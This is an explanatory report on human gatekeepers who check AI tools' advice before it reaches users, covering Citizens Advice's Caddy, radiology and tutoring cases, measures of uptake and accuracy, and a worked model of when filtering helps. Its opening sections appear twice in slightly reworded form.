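# Human gatekeepers for AI advice: effects on adoption and accuracy

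## What a human gatekeeper does

A human gatekeeper decides whether, and in what form, an AI tool's output reaches someone else. This arrangement suits fields such as legal help, medicine and university advising, where a wrong answer has serious consequences and the person asking cannot easily check it.

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free legal and social advice in England and Wales, uses an AI tool named Caddy. An adviser types a question about a client's problem, and Caddy drafts an answer from government web pages and the charity's own guidance. According to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, the draft then goes to a supervisor, who can add edits before pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the adviser receives the answer with any edits and puts it into her own words for the client. After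 a thumbs down, she sees the supervisor's comments instead of the draft, according to *Introducing Caddy*, a guide to the tool.

### The parties, and where the gatekeeper acts

The design involves a tool, a gatekeeper, and an end user who receives the advice and acts on it. The end user is usually a patient, a pupil or a customer. With Caddy, the end user is an adviser, who in turn advises a client. The UK government's short case description, *Caddy*, reports that advisers with access to the tool were twice as likely to feel confident in giving advice, but this does not show how clients fared.

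A gatekeeper can act at two points. In a release decision, the gatekeeper decides once, after the tool is tested, whether users get it at all. In output review, the gatekeeper checks each output before the user sees it. A hospital may well use both. In the radiology examples in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides one inaccurate output and changes the report, while a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups and a clinical lead suspends its use. The radiologist can keep the good outputs and stop the bad ones, but has to look at every case. The committee decides only once, but has to accept good and bad outputs together, at least within each patient group.

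Some systems may combine live checks with answers vetted in advance. The team behind Caddy wants to build a bank of fully vetted answers that advisers could use without waiting for a supervisor, so that one check would serve many later questions. Live checking already seems to have become less strict. *Building better frontline services*, a more recent government page, reports that Caddy is used in over 40 local offices and describes it as sending responses for human checks "when needed".

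In output review the gatekeeper has four possible actions.

| Action | What the user receives | What the user has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The tool's answer, unchanged | The AI's advice, and the knowledge that an expert let it through, if anyone tells her so |
| Edit | A changed version | A blend, in which she usually cannot tell the tool's part from the expert's |
| Withhold | Nothing, or a notice that no answer is coming | Her own judgement, or another source if she has one |
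| Replace | The gatekeeper's own answer | Ordinary expert advice, at an expert's pace |

A thumbs down in Caddy falls between withholding an answer and replacing it, because the supervisor's comment can range from "ask again" to a full answer. A gatekeeper who only decides whether to release a tool has fewer options: approve it, withhold it, or approve it for some users and some questions.

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of mistake. A false pass is letting a wrong output through, and a false block is withholding a right output or making it worse. The harm from a false block depends on what else the user can turn to. A trainee who can ask a colleague loses a few minutes, but a person with a tax deadline and nobody to ask may lose much more.

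### Arrangements that look similar

People use the term "human in the loop" for output review and for many other roles. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that the term covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. Three arrangements are easy to confuse with gatekeeping.

In the most common arrangement, an expert uses AI advice to make her own decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls this the AI-as-advisor approach and describes it as the dominant way to combine predictive AI with human experts. The expert weighs the tool's output against other evidence and passes on only her decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied such a case in selective US college admissions. They used two scoring models that performed about equally well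 overall but placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. If an expert's decision depends on which model's score she sees, she is passing the tool's quirks on to the applicant instead of filtering them out.

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, are a borderline case of gatekeeping. An algorithm proposes candidates for a vacancy, and a recruiter decides whom to contact. To the job seeker, the recruiter is filtering an AI's matches, but she may also skip the list and search the database herself, and she is responsible for the result. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that candidate lists were fairest by gender when recruiters looked at the algorithm's proposals and then searched on their own. The recruiters chose which vacancies to view proposals for, so part of that difference may come from the vacancies.

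A supervisor who watches a running system and can stop it also differs from a gatekeeper. Baum and Laux distinguish the two by what happens if the human does nothing. The human is a "gate" if no output takes effect without her approval, and a "switch" if every output takes effect unless she vetoes it. The delay before review doesn't matter, since a reviewer who clears a batch once a day, before anything goes out, can still stop each output. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. These tutors could not stop any outputs, because they read logs of conversations that students had already had with an AI assistant.

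Lastly, a user may filter the AI's output without a gatekeeper. This direct access is the baseline for judging whether a gatekeeper helps. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts by people who use chatbots for legal problems. In 15 of the posts, just under a tenth, people put the same question to several chatbots and compared the answers. Others posted a chatbot's answer and asked strangers to correct it. These strangers are somewhat like reviewers, but the user already has the answer and can act on it whatever they reply.

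### What the neighbouring evidence can tell us

Much of the evidence on human checks comes from these arrangements, especially from experts who use AI advice for their own decisions. Some of it applies well to gatekeepers.

The ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones should transfer best, because a gatekeeper reviewing a draft faces the same problem as an expert reviewing a recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual AI-advice workflow with one in which the human and the AI each judge a case independently. In a comparison that drew on more than 50,000 human choices made with explained AI advice, independent judgement did better, except where the humans were no more accurate than a coin flip. In the paper's model, the usual workflow does worse because people separate correct from incorrect advice poorly and rely on advice too little overall.

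I would expect only the poor separation to carry over reliably.

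## What a human gatekeeper does

A human gatekeeper decides whether an AI tool's output reaches someone else, and in what form. Gatekeepers suit fields where a wrong answer can do serious harm and the person asking cannot easily check it, such as legal help, medicine and university advising.

Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free legal and social advice in England and Wales, uses an AI tool named Caddy. An adviser types a question about a client's problem, and Caddy drafts an answer from government web pages and the charity's own guidance. The draft goes to a supervisor, who can add edits before pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, according to Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. If the supervisor approves the draft, the adviser receives it with any additions and puts it into her own words for the client. If the supervisor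 rejects it, the adviser sees the supervisor's comments instead of the draft, according to *Introducing Caddy*, a guide to the tool.

### The parties, and where the gatekeeper acts

The design involves a tool, a gatekeeper, and an end user who receives the advice and acts on it. The end user is usually a patient, pupil or customer, but with Caddy it is an adviser, who then advises a client. The UK government's short case description, *Caddy*, reports that advisers with access to the tool were twice as likely to feel confident in giving advice, but this doesn't show how clients fared.

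A gatekeeper can make a release decision, which is a one-off choice, after a tool is tested, about whether users get it at all. A gatekeeper can also do output review, which means checking each output before the user sees it. A hospital may well use both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives examples for a radiology tool in which a radiologist overrides an inaccurate output and changes the report, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends its use. The radiologist can keep the good outputs and stop the bad ones, but has to look at every case. The committee looks at far fewer cases, but has to accept or reject the good and bad outputs together for each patient group.

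Gatekeeping can combine checks on live answers with answers vetted in advance. The team behind Caddy wants to build a bank of vetted answers that advisers could use without waiting for a supervisor, so that one check would cover many later questions. Checking of live answers already seems to have loosened. *Building better frontline services*, a more recent government page, reports that Caddy is in over 40 local offices and describes it as sending responses for human checks "when needed".

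In output review the gatekeeper has four possible actions.

| Action | What the user receives | What the user has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The tool's answer, unchanged | The AI's advice, and the knowledge that an expert let it through, if anyone tells her so |
| Edit | A changed version | A blend, in which she often cannot tell the tool's part from the expert's |
| Withhold | Nothing, or a notice that no answer is coming | Her own judgement, or another source if she has one |
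| Replace | The gatekeeper's own answer | Ordinary expert advice, at an expert's pace |

A thumbs down in Caddy falls between withholding an answer and replacing it, because the supervisor's comment can be anything from "ask again" to a full answer. A gatekeeper who only decides on a tool's release has fewer options: release it, withhold it, or release it for some users and some questions.

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of mistake: a false pass, which lets a wrong output through, and a false block, which withholds a right output or makes it worse. The harm from a false block depends on the user's alternatives. A trainee who can ask a colleague loses a few minutes, but a person with a tax deadline and nobody to ask may lose much more.

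### Arrangements that look similar

People use "human in the loop" to mean output review and many other things besides. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that it covers both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. Three arrangements are easy to confuse with gatekeeping.

In the most common arrangement, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls the AI-as-advisor approach, an expert uses AI advice to make her own decision. She weighs the tool's output against other evidence, and nobody after her receives it as advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied such a case in selective US college admissions. It used two scoring models that performed about equally well overall but placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. If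 an expert's decision depends on which model's score she sees, she is letting arbitrary differences between the models affect the applicant.

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, are a borderline case. An algorithm proposes candidates for a vacancy, and a recruiter decides whom to contact. From the job seeker's side, the recruiter is filtering an AI's matches, but she can also skip the list and search the database herself, and she is responsible for the result. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that the candidate lists were fairest by gender when recruiters looked at the algorithm's proposals and then searched on their own. The recruiters chose when to look at the proposals, so differences between vacancies may explain part of this result.

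A supervisor who watches a running system and can stop it is in a different position. Baum and Laux distinguish the roles by what happens if the human does nothing. They call the human a "gate" if no output takes effect without her approval, and a "switch" if every output takes effect unless she vetoes it. A reviewer who clears outputs in a daily batch can still stop each one, because nothing goes out before she has reviewed it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. They could not stop outputs, because they read logs of conversations that students had already had with an AI assistant.

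Lastly, a user may have direct access to the AI and filter its output alone. This is the baseline for judging whether a gatekeeper helps. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts about using chatbots for legal problems. In 15 of the posts, just under a tenth, people asked several chatbots the same question and compared the answers. Some users posted a chatbot's answer and asked Reddit to correct or confirm it. People who reply act somewhat like reviewers, but the user already has the answer and can act on it regardless of the replies.

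### What carries over to gatekeepers

Much of the evidence on human checks comes from these arrangements, above all from experts who use AI advice for their own decisions. The findings on how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones should transfer best, because a gatekeeper reviewing a draft faces the same problem as an expert reviewing a recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual advice workflow with one in which the human and the AI each judge a case independently. Independent judgement did better, even in a comparison with more than 50,000 human choices in which people received explanations along with the advice. The exception was where the humans were no more accurate than a coin flip. According to the paper's model, the usual workflow does worse because people separate correct from incorrect advice poorly and rely on advice too little overall.

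Only the poor separation of right from wrong outputs is likely to carry over to gatekeepers unchanged. How readily people accept an output depends partly on what they stand to lose, which is different for a gatekeeper. A user may complain about a wrong answer that got through, but nobody notices a good answer that was blocked, so gatekeepers have a reason to reject. A long queue encourages them to approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval of each decision becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

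*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect deserve investigation. Some scores were erroneous, but the workers followed the tool only in part, and the paper concludes that humans can help guard against such errors. This finding may not generalise to other gatekeepers. Call workers have the caller's account as well as the score, while a gatekeeper who reads a chatbot's answer may have no more information about the user than the chatbot has. The workers had also done the job before the tool arrived, so the paper doesn't show whether newcomers would behave the same way.

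In most of these studies, the person who checks the advice also acts on it, so the results do not carry over to how users respond when somebody else has checked it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, found that people chose an algorithm 7 percentage points more often if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations themselves. A bank customer gains no such control when a stranger checks the advice. *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* is more relevant because it compares how people use advice from human-in-the-loop systems, algorithms and human experts. It describes the value people place on advice produced jointly by humans and algorithms as underexplored.

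### Measuring uptake and accuracy

Uptake is how often people choose to use the AI's advice, or how closely their decisions follow it. Researchers use several measures of uptake, and their results are not interchangeable.

The simplest measure is which adviser people choose. Sele and Chugunova let participants delegate a decision to an algorithm or to an equally accurate human, and participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 45% to 86% of participants adopted a pricing algorithm, depending on the round and whether the algorithm made the decision or only recommended one.

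Other studies record a person's answer before and after she sees the advice. The usual statistic is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{second answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 60 and moves to 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it fully, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used this measure with crowdworkers who answered two-way questions on a sliding scale. Everyone saw the same advice, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label affected how often people changed their answer, but those who changed it used the advice in much the same way under both labels. A single measure of uptake can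 therefore combine the decision to use advice at all with the decision about how far to follow it.

A gatekeeper also makes adoption harder to measure. If she edits an answer, the user's agreement with the tool's original draft doesn't measure adoption, because the user never saw that draft. Counting a withheld answer as a rejection is also a mistake, since the gatekeeper made that choice and the user had nothing to adopt.

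For yes-or-no questions, accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right, and for quantities it is the average distance from the true value. Higher uptake does not always bring higher accuracy. When Vodrahalli and colleagues asked people to spot sarcasm, participants acted more often on advice with the human label, yet accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points under both labels. The researchers attributed this to more of the advice being wrong in that task, so that following it helped less.

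An approval rate measures how often gatekeepers accept the AI's answers, which can differ from how often those answers are correct. *Caddy* reports that 80% of the tool's responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and Stanford Justice Innovation restates this as correct answers "8 out of 10 times". The two rates are equal only if the supervisors made no mistakes or their mistakes cancelled out. The same caution applies to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), which reports that overseeing doctors accepted a diagnostic chatbot's message to the patient, sometimes after edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

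### Two tendencies in how people treat machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a gatekeeper, it produces false passes. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) stresses that formal authority does not protect against this bias, since a person may keep the final say while the system shapes what she pays attention to and how sure she feels. Better tools can make the problem worse. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua on "falling asleep at the wheel", in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was of higher quality. The evidence of bias is the errors that a person accepts but would have caught working alone. Frequent agreement is not enough to show bias, because agreeing with a good tool is usually right.

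Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. The term goes back to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who defined it, according to *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, as forecasters often choosing a human forecaster even though evidence-based algorithms predict more accurately. It can lead a gatekeeper to block good advice or an end user to ignore it. One possible source is how people interpret mistakes. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that when an AI fails at a task humans find easy, people take this as strong evidence that it performs badly overall, which need not be true. But the aversion is far from universal. Sele and Chugunova's participants mostly preferred the algorithm, and Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no systematic preference for human answers to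 economic questions. When users already trust the tool, there is less reluctance for a human check to overcome.

### The two effects of a gatekeeper

Asked at a Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO) event whether Caddy's supervisor was an unnecessary step, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice said the human check is vital for "maintaining reliability and user trust" (SCVO, *Building Caddy*, 2025). The gatekeeper affects reliability by stopping some outputs and changing others, and may get either wrong. Trust concerns what users do with the advice once they know a person has looked at it.

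Either effect can occur without the other. If a supervisor approves every draft, advisers receive the same answers as they would without the check, but they may follow them more readily, including the wrong ones. A reviewer whom users don't know about can improve the advice without making them less wary of it. To tell the effects apart, a researcher has to make two comparisons. The first gives two groups the same advice but tells only one of them about the check. The second compares filtered with unfiltered advice while both groups believe the same thing about where it came from.

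## When filtering raises accuracy: a worked model

A gatekeeper who stops wrong outputs also stops some right ones, and users who get no advice rely on their own judgement, which may be worse than the AI's. A small model can help weigh these gains and losses. It is an illustration created for this report, and its numbers are assumptions except where a source is named.

### The model

Suppose that an AI tool answers questions and that every answer is either right or wrong. The model needs five probabilities:

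- $q$: the AI's output is right.
- $r$: the gatekeeper passes an output that is right. Her rate of false blocks is $1-r$.
- $w$: the gatekeeper passes an output that is wrong. This is her rate of false passes.
- $u$: a user who sees advice follows it. This is uptake.
- $p$: a user is right without the advice, either because she ignores it or because none arrives.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow advice from how well they distinguish different cases. The model here follows that approach by keeping $u$ separate from $r$ and $w$.

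The model also assumes that users follow right and wrong advice equally often, that they learn nothing from an output being withheld, and that their own errors are independent of the AI's. The last assumption is the least realistic, because questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too.

Under direct access, users follow the AI with probability $u$ and rely on themselves otherwise:

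$$A_{\text{direct}} = uq + (1-u)p = p + u(q-p)$$

With a gatekeeper, it is easiest to start from $p$ and count the cases in which advice changes the result. Advice turns a wrong decision into a right one when the AI is right, the gatekeeper passes the output, the user follows it, and she would have been wrong alone. That happens with probability $q \cdot r \cdot u \cdot (1-p)$. Advice spoils a decision when a wrong output gets through to a user who follows it and would have been right alone, which has probability $(1-q) \cdot w \cdot u \cdot p$. So:

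$$A_{\text{gate}} = p + u\,[\,qr(1-p) - (1-q)wp\,]$$

If the gatekeeper passes everything, $r$ and $w$ are both 1 and the formula reduces to the one for direct access.

*Beyond AI advice* has a closely related formula for an expert who receives AI advice and makes the decision herself. It uses the rates at which she follows correct and incorrect advice that contradicts her. Replacing these rates with $ur$ and $uw$, respectively, gives the formula above. In the model here, two people share the job, so a wrong output does harm only if the gatekeeper passes it and the user follows it.

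### The bar a gatekeeper must clear

If uptake is the same with and without the gatekeeper, she raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{1-w}{1-r} > \frac{q(1-p)}{(1-q)p}$$

The left side is the share of wrong outputs the gatekeeper stops, divided by the share of right outputs she stops. She raises accuracy when this ratio exceeds the right side, that is, when the outputs she withholds are right less often than users are on their own.

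The bar rises steeply as the AI improves. The table takes users who are right 60% of the time without advice.

| AI accuracy ($q$) | Bar | Most right outputs she can block if she stops half the errors | Most right outputs she can block if she stops every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.6 | 32% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 8% | 17% |
| 0.98 | 33 | 1.5% | 3% |

With an AI that is right 98% of the time, a gatekeeper who catches every error still lowers accuracy if she blocks more than about 3% of the right outputs. There are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so even a small rate of false blocks affects many users.

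A gatekeeper who passes 90% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones has a ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5. That is above the threshold for the 70% AI but just below the threshold for the 90% AI. Out of 100 outputs from the 90% AI, she withholds 9 right ones and 5 wrong ones. The withheld outputs are right 64% of the time, slightly more often than users are on their own.

A better AI can also make the gatekeeper less discerning. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), whether a stronger AI improves the joint result depends on how much effort workers still put in, and that effort depends on how capable they believe the AI is. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort at all grows without limit as the AI's accuracy improves.

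An approval rate cannot settle whether a gatekeeper clears the bar. In a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors accepted 74.4% of 3,617 messages drafted by an AI tutor without changing them, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Now imagine two gatekeepers who each pass about 74% of outputs and withhold the rest. One of them checks a 90% AI, passing 77% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones. Her ratio is about 2 against a bar of 6, so she does harm. The other checks a 76% AI, passing 95% of right outputs and 9% of wrong ones. Her ratio is about 18 against a bar of about 2, so she helps a great deal. (The tutors' other drafts were not all wrong, either. Among their rewrites, 17.7% involved ten characters or fewer, often to delete an emoji.)

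### When the check changes uptake

Uptake has stayed fixed so far, but in the next table it rises from 0.68 to 0.79, with the same gatekeeper ($r = 0.9$, $w = 0.5$) and the same users ($p = 0.6$). A rise of 11 percentage points is plausible but not certain. It lies between the 7-point rise in Sele and Chugunova's experiment and the 18.4-point rise in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, where a clinician's involvement made people more likely to say they would choose a medical visit.

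| Arrangement | Accuracy with a strong AI ($q = 0.9$) | Accuracy with a weak AI ($q = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access, uptake 0.68 | 0.804 | 0.464 |
| Gatekeeper, uptake 0.68 | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gatekeeper, uptake 0.79 | 0.832 | 0.572 |
| Direct access, uptake 0.79 | 0.837 | 0.442 |

With the strong AI, the gatekeeper lowers users' accuracy by 0.4 percentage points if uptake stays the same. If her presence raises uptake to 0.79, their accuracy is almost 3 points higher than under direct access. An uptake of just over 0.69 is enough to match direct access. The last row shows that the whole gain comes from uptake, since users would be slightly more accurate still if something else raised their uptake of the unfiltered AI's advice to 0.79.

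The pattern reverses for the weak AI. The filter raises accuracy by 11 points at equal uptake, but the extra trust lowers it. The outputs that get through are right only 55% of the time, compared with 60% for users alone, so every additional person who follows the advice lowers the average. Higher uptake helps only if the outputs that reach users are more accurate than the users. For this AI, the gatekeeper would have to pass right outputs at least 2.25 times as often as wrong ones, but she passes them only 1.8 times as often. The best choice is not to release the tool, which leaves accuracy at 0.600.

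Withholding some advice may affect uptake of the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested an AI that withheld its advice on randomly chosen personal finance decisions. Acceptance of the remaining advice rose among people who considered themselves experts and tended to fall among the others. Because the AI withheld the advice, the experiment is only suggestive for human gatekeepers, but a single value of $u$ probably hides similar differences between people.

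### How much more to trust an output that passed

A user who knows that a gatekeeper passed an output should trust it more, by an amount that depends on how much more readily she passes right outputs than wrong ones. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right} \mid \text{passed})}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{passed})} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r}{w}$$

With the strong AI, the odds that an output is right are 9 to 1 before the check. The gatekeeper's approval multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which gives 16.2 to 1, so trust should rise from 0.90 to about 0.94. If she passes everything, the multiplier is 1 and her approval is no reason for extra trust, however senior she is. To justify a trust of 0.99, she would have to pass right outputs at 11 times the rate of wrong ones.

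The assumed multiplier of 1.8 is not unusually low. In the data behind *Beyond AI advice*, people adopted AI advice that contradicted their own view 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.7. However, these people were defending answers they had already given, which a gatekeeper doesn't have to do.

A rise from 0.90 to 0.94 also gives a user little reason to change what she does. Someone who is right 60% of the time on her own should follow the strong AI whether or not its advice has been checked. Only users who are right between 90% and 94% of the time on their own should ignore the unchecked advice and follow the checked advice. The jump in uptake raised accuracy in the example because users had been making too little use of a good tool, and the check happened to reassure them enough to use it more.

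### Unequal costs and the gatekeeper's strictness

Accuracy counts all mistakes alike, which is often wrong. A false pass may lead a patient to take a dangerous dose, while a false block may only send her to a pharmacist. Let $K$ be the cost of a decision that wrong advice spoiled, relative to the cost of a decision that went wrong for lack of right advice. The bar becomes

$$\frac{1-w}{1-r} > \frac{q(1-p)}{(1-q)pK}$$

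If bad advice does twice as much harm as missing advice, the bar for the 90% AI falls from 6 to 3, and the gatekeeper with a ratio of 5 now clears it. With the 98% AI, she needs a $K$ above about 6.5. But for a person with a deadline and nobody else to ask, missing advice might do three times as much harm as bad advice, and then the bar for the 90% AI rises to 18.

A gatekeeper can respond to these costs by being stricter or more lenient. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, in which an observer tries to pick out a signal among noise. Signal detection theory separates the observer's ability to tell signal from noise from the threshold at which she responds. The appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows how to calculate the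 best threshold from the observer's ability, how common the signal is, and the costs and benefits of each outcome, for the standard case of bell-shaped distributions.

This calculation changes the conclusion about the gatekeeper with the 90% AI. She passes 90% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, but with the same ability she could be stricter or more lenient. If all mistakes are equally bad, she should be far more lenient and block only the outputs that look worst to her. She would then stop about 22% of wrong outputs and only 2% of right ones. Her ratio would rise to nearly 11, and accuracy at an uptake of 0.68 would be 0.808, slightly above the 0.804 of direct access. If bad advice is ten times as harmful as missing advice, she should instead stop about 85% of wrong outputs, even though she would also block 40% of right ones.

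A gatekeeper who misses the bar may be able to meet it by changing her threshold, without better judgement. But with the 98% AI and equal costs, even the best threshold would have her stop only about 2% of the errors, and users would gain almost nothing. An organisation that pays for such a check needs either a gatekeeper with better judgement or errors serious enough to justify a strict one.

Review also takes the reviewer's time. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for when to send a machine's reading of a document to a person. Review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. If a reviewer corrects half of the 90% AI's errors and adds none, the chance of an error falls from 10% to 5%, so review is worthwhile only if an error costs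 more than 20 times as much as a review. With the 98% AI, an error must cost more than 100 times as much as a review.

### Gatekeepers who edit

Editing changes the arithmetic, because the user always receives something. Suppose the gatekeeper edits every output that she would otherwise have withheld. Let $g$ be the share of the wrong ones that she puts right, and $d$ the share of the right ones that she spoils. The advice that reaches users is then right with probability

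$$q_{\text{edited}} = q - q(1-r)d + (1-q)(1-w)g$$

and accuracy is $p + u(q_{\text{edited}} - p)$. At equal uptake, editing helps if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers. How good users are on their own no longer affects whether the check helps.

The original gatekeeper for the 90% AI objects to 9 right outputs and 5 wrong ones in every 100. If she edits these outputs, repairing 40% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones, she gains 2 right answers and loses 0.9. The advice is then right 91.1% of the time, and users reach an accuracy of 0.811, compared with 0.800 when she withheld the same outputs. At that repair rate, she would do net harm only if she spoiled more than 22% of the right outputs she edited.

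Some models leave out this kind of damage. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, the reviewer either corrects an AI error or misses it, and never makes a right output wrong. A check therefore can't lower accuracy, so the model can't show when a gatekeeper does harm. Lonkar proposes that evaluators separately count reviewers' unnecessary changes to right outputs, which would help to estimate $d$.

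Detecting errors and repairing them are different skills. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested AI reviewers that sent answers back to another AI step for revision. An AI that reviewed its own work detected the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but did raise accuracy. Its rejections led to a repair 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the self-reviewer. The self-reviewer did little damage mainly because the revision step ignored 83% of its mistaken rejections. A junior adviser might not feel free to ignore a supervisor's rejections.

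### Delay

A check takes time, and some users will act before the answer arrives. If a share $t$ of users can't wait and rely on their own judgement, the benefit of the filtered advice shrinks in proportion:

$$A_{\text{gate}} = p + (1-t)\,u\,[\,qr(1-p) - (1-q)wp\,]$$

In the favourable case, with the strong AI and an uptake of 0.79 among those who wait, accuracy was 0.832. If 10% of users can't wait, it falls to 0.809, and at about 12% filtering is no more accurate than direct access. These figures exclude any harm the wait does to the users who stay. If the queue grows at busy times, the losses would be greatest then.

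### Shared blind spots

Assuming that users judge independently of the AI's errors makes gatekeepers look better than they are. Blocking a wrong output helps less if the user was likely to get the question wrong anyway. Suppose that users are right 60% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time on the questions that the AI, which is 90% accurate, gets wrong. To raise accuracy, a gatekeeper must then be more than 8.5 times as likely to block a wrong output as a correct one, up from 6 times.

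The gatekeeper can also share the AI's weak points. Suppose she blocks 10% of right outputs and catches three quarters of the errors she is able to recognise. If she could recognise every kind of error, her ratio would be 7.5, above the threshold of 6. If a third of the AI's errors are of a kind she can't recognise, she catches only half of all errors, and her ratio drops to 5, below the threshold. A test that contained only recognisable errors would still put her ratio at 7.5.

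*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt a tool, by having clinicians and the AI judge the same cases separately. In its hypothetical example, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. If the questions are yes-or-no and the clinician passes an output whenever it matches her own answer, she would let through 20% of the AI's errors, and 1.7% of the outputs she passes would be wrong. With independent errors, those figures would be 9.5% and 0.8%.

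Some overlap is likely in practice. Amoei and colleagues note that mammography lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. They also suggest that a language model trained on medical text may learn the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Having a second AI help the gatekeeper check may not solve the problem, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors.

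Amoei and colleagues also warn that a model can become more accurate on average while complementing its human partner less well. Suppose the 90% AI improves to 95% because it stops making only the errors that the gatekeeper used to catch. She now catches no errors, and 5% of all outputs are still errors that reach users, as before. She also still blocks a tenth of the correct outputs, so at an uptake of 0.68, accuracy is 0.812 with her and 0.838 without her.

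## Testing a tool before users get it

Whether a tool is worth releasing depends on how often it is right and how often users would be right without it. In the worked model, both numbers were given. In practice, a gatekeeper deciding whether to release a tool has to estimate them from a test, usually before anyone has relied on the tool.

### The steps of a release decision

The gatekeeper should start by choosing test cases that resemble the questions her users will ask, and she needs a way to establish the right answers without the tool. Good results elsewhere are a poor substitute for a local test. Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, supplied hospitals with a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two in every three cases, according to the University of Melbourne's *Deployed worldwide. Validated nowhere*, which argues that a local trial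 before release would have exposed the problem. Many hospitals still skip local testing. In 2023 survey data, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested the models' accuracy locally and 44% had tested for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). Hospitals with more resources were more likely to test.

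Next, the gatekeeper can run the tool on live cases without showing anyone its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call this a silent trial, and others call it a shadow trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a test at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The team hid the predictions from clinicians and then compared them with the actual stays. Hiding the output protects patients from a bad tool. It also prevents doctors from acting on a prediction, which could change the outcome and distort the test.

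The value of a silent trial depends on how well the tool's answers are checked. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical performance scores, but far fewer checked the outputs against what on-site clinicians had determined about the patients. No formal guidelines exist for running these trials.

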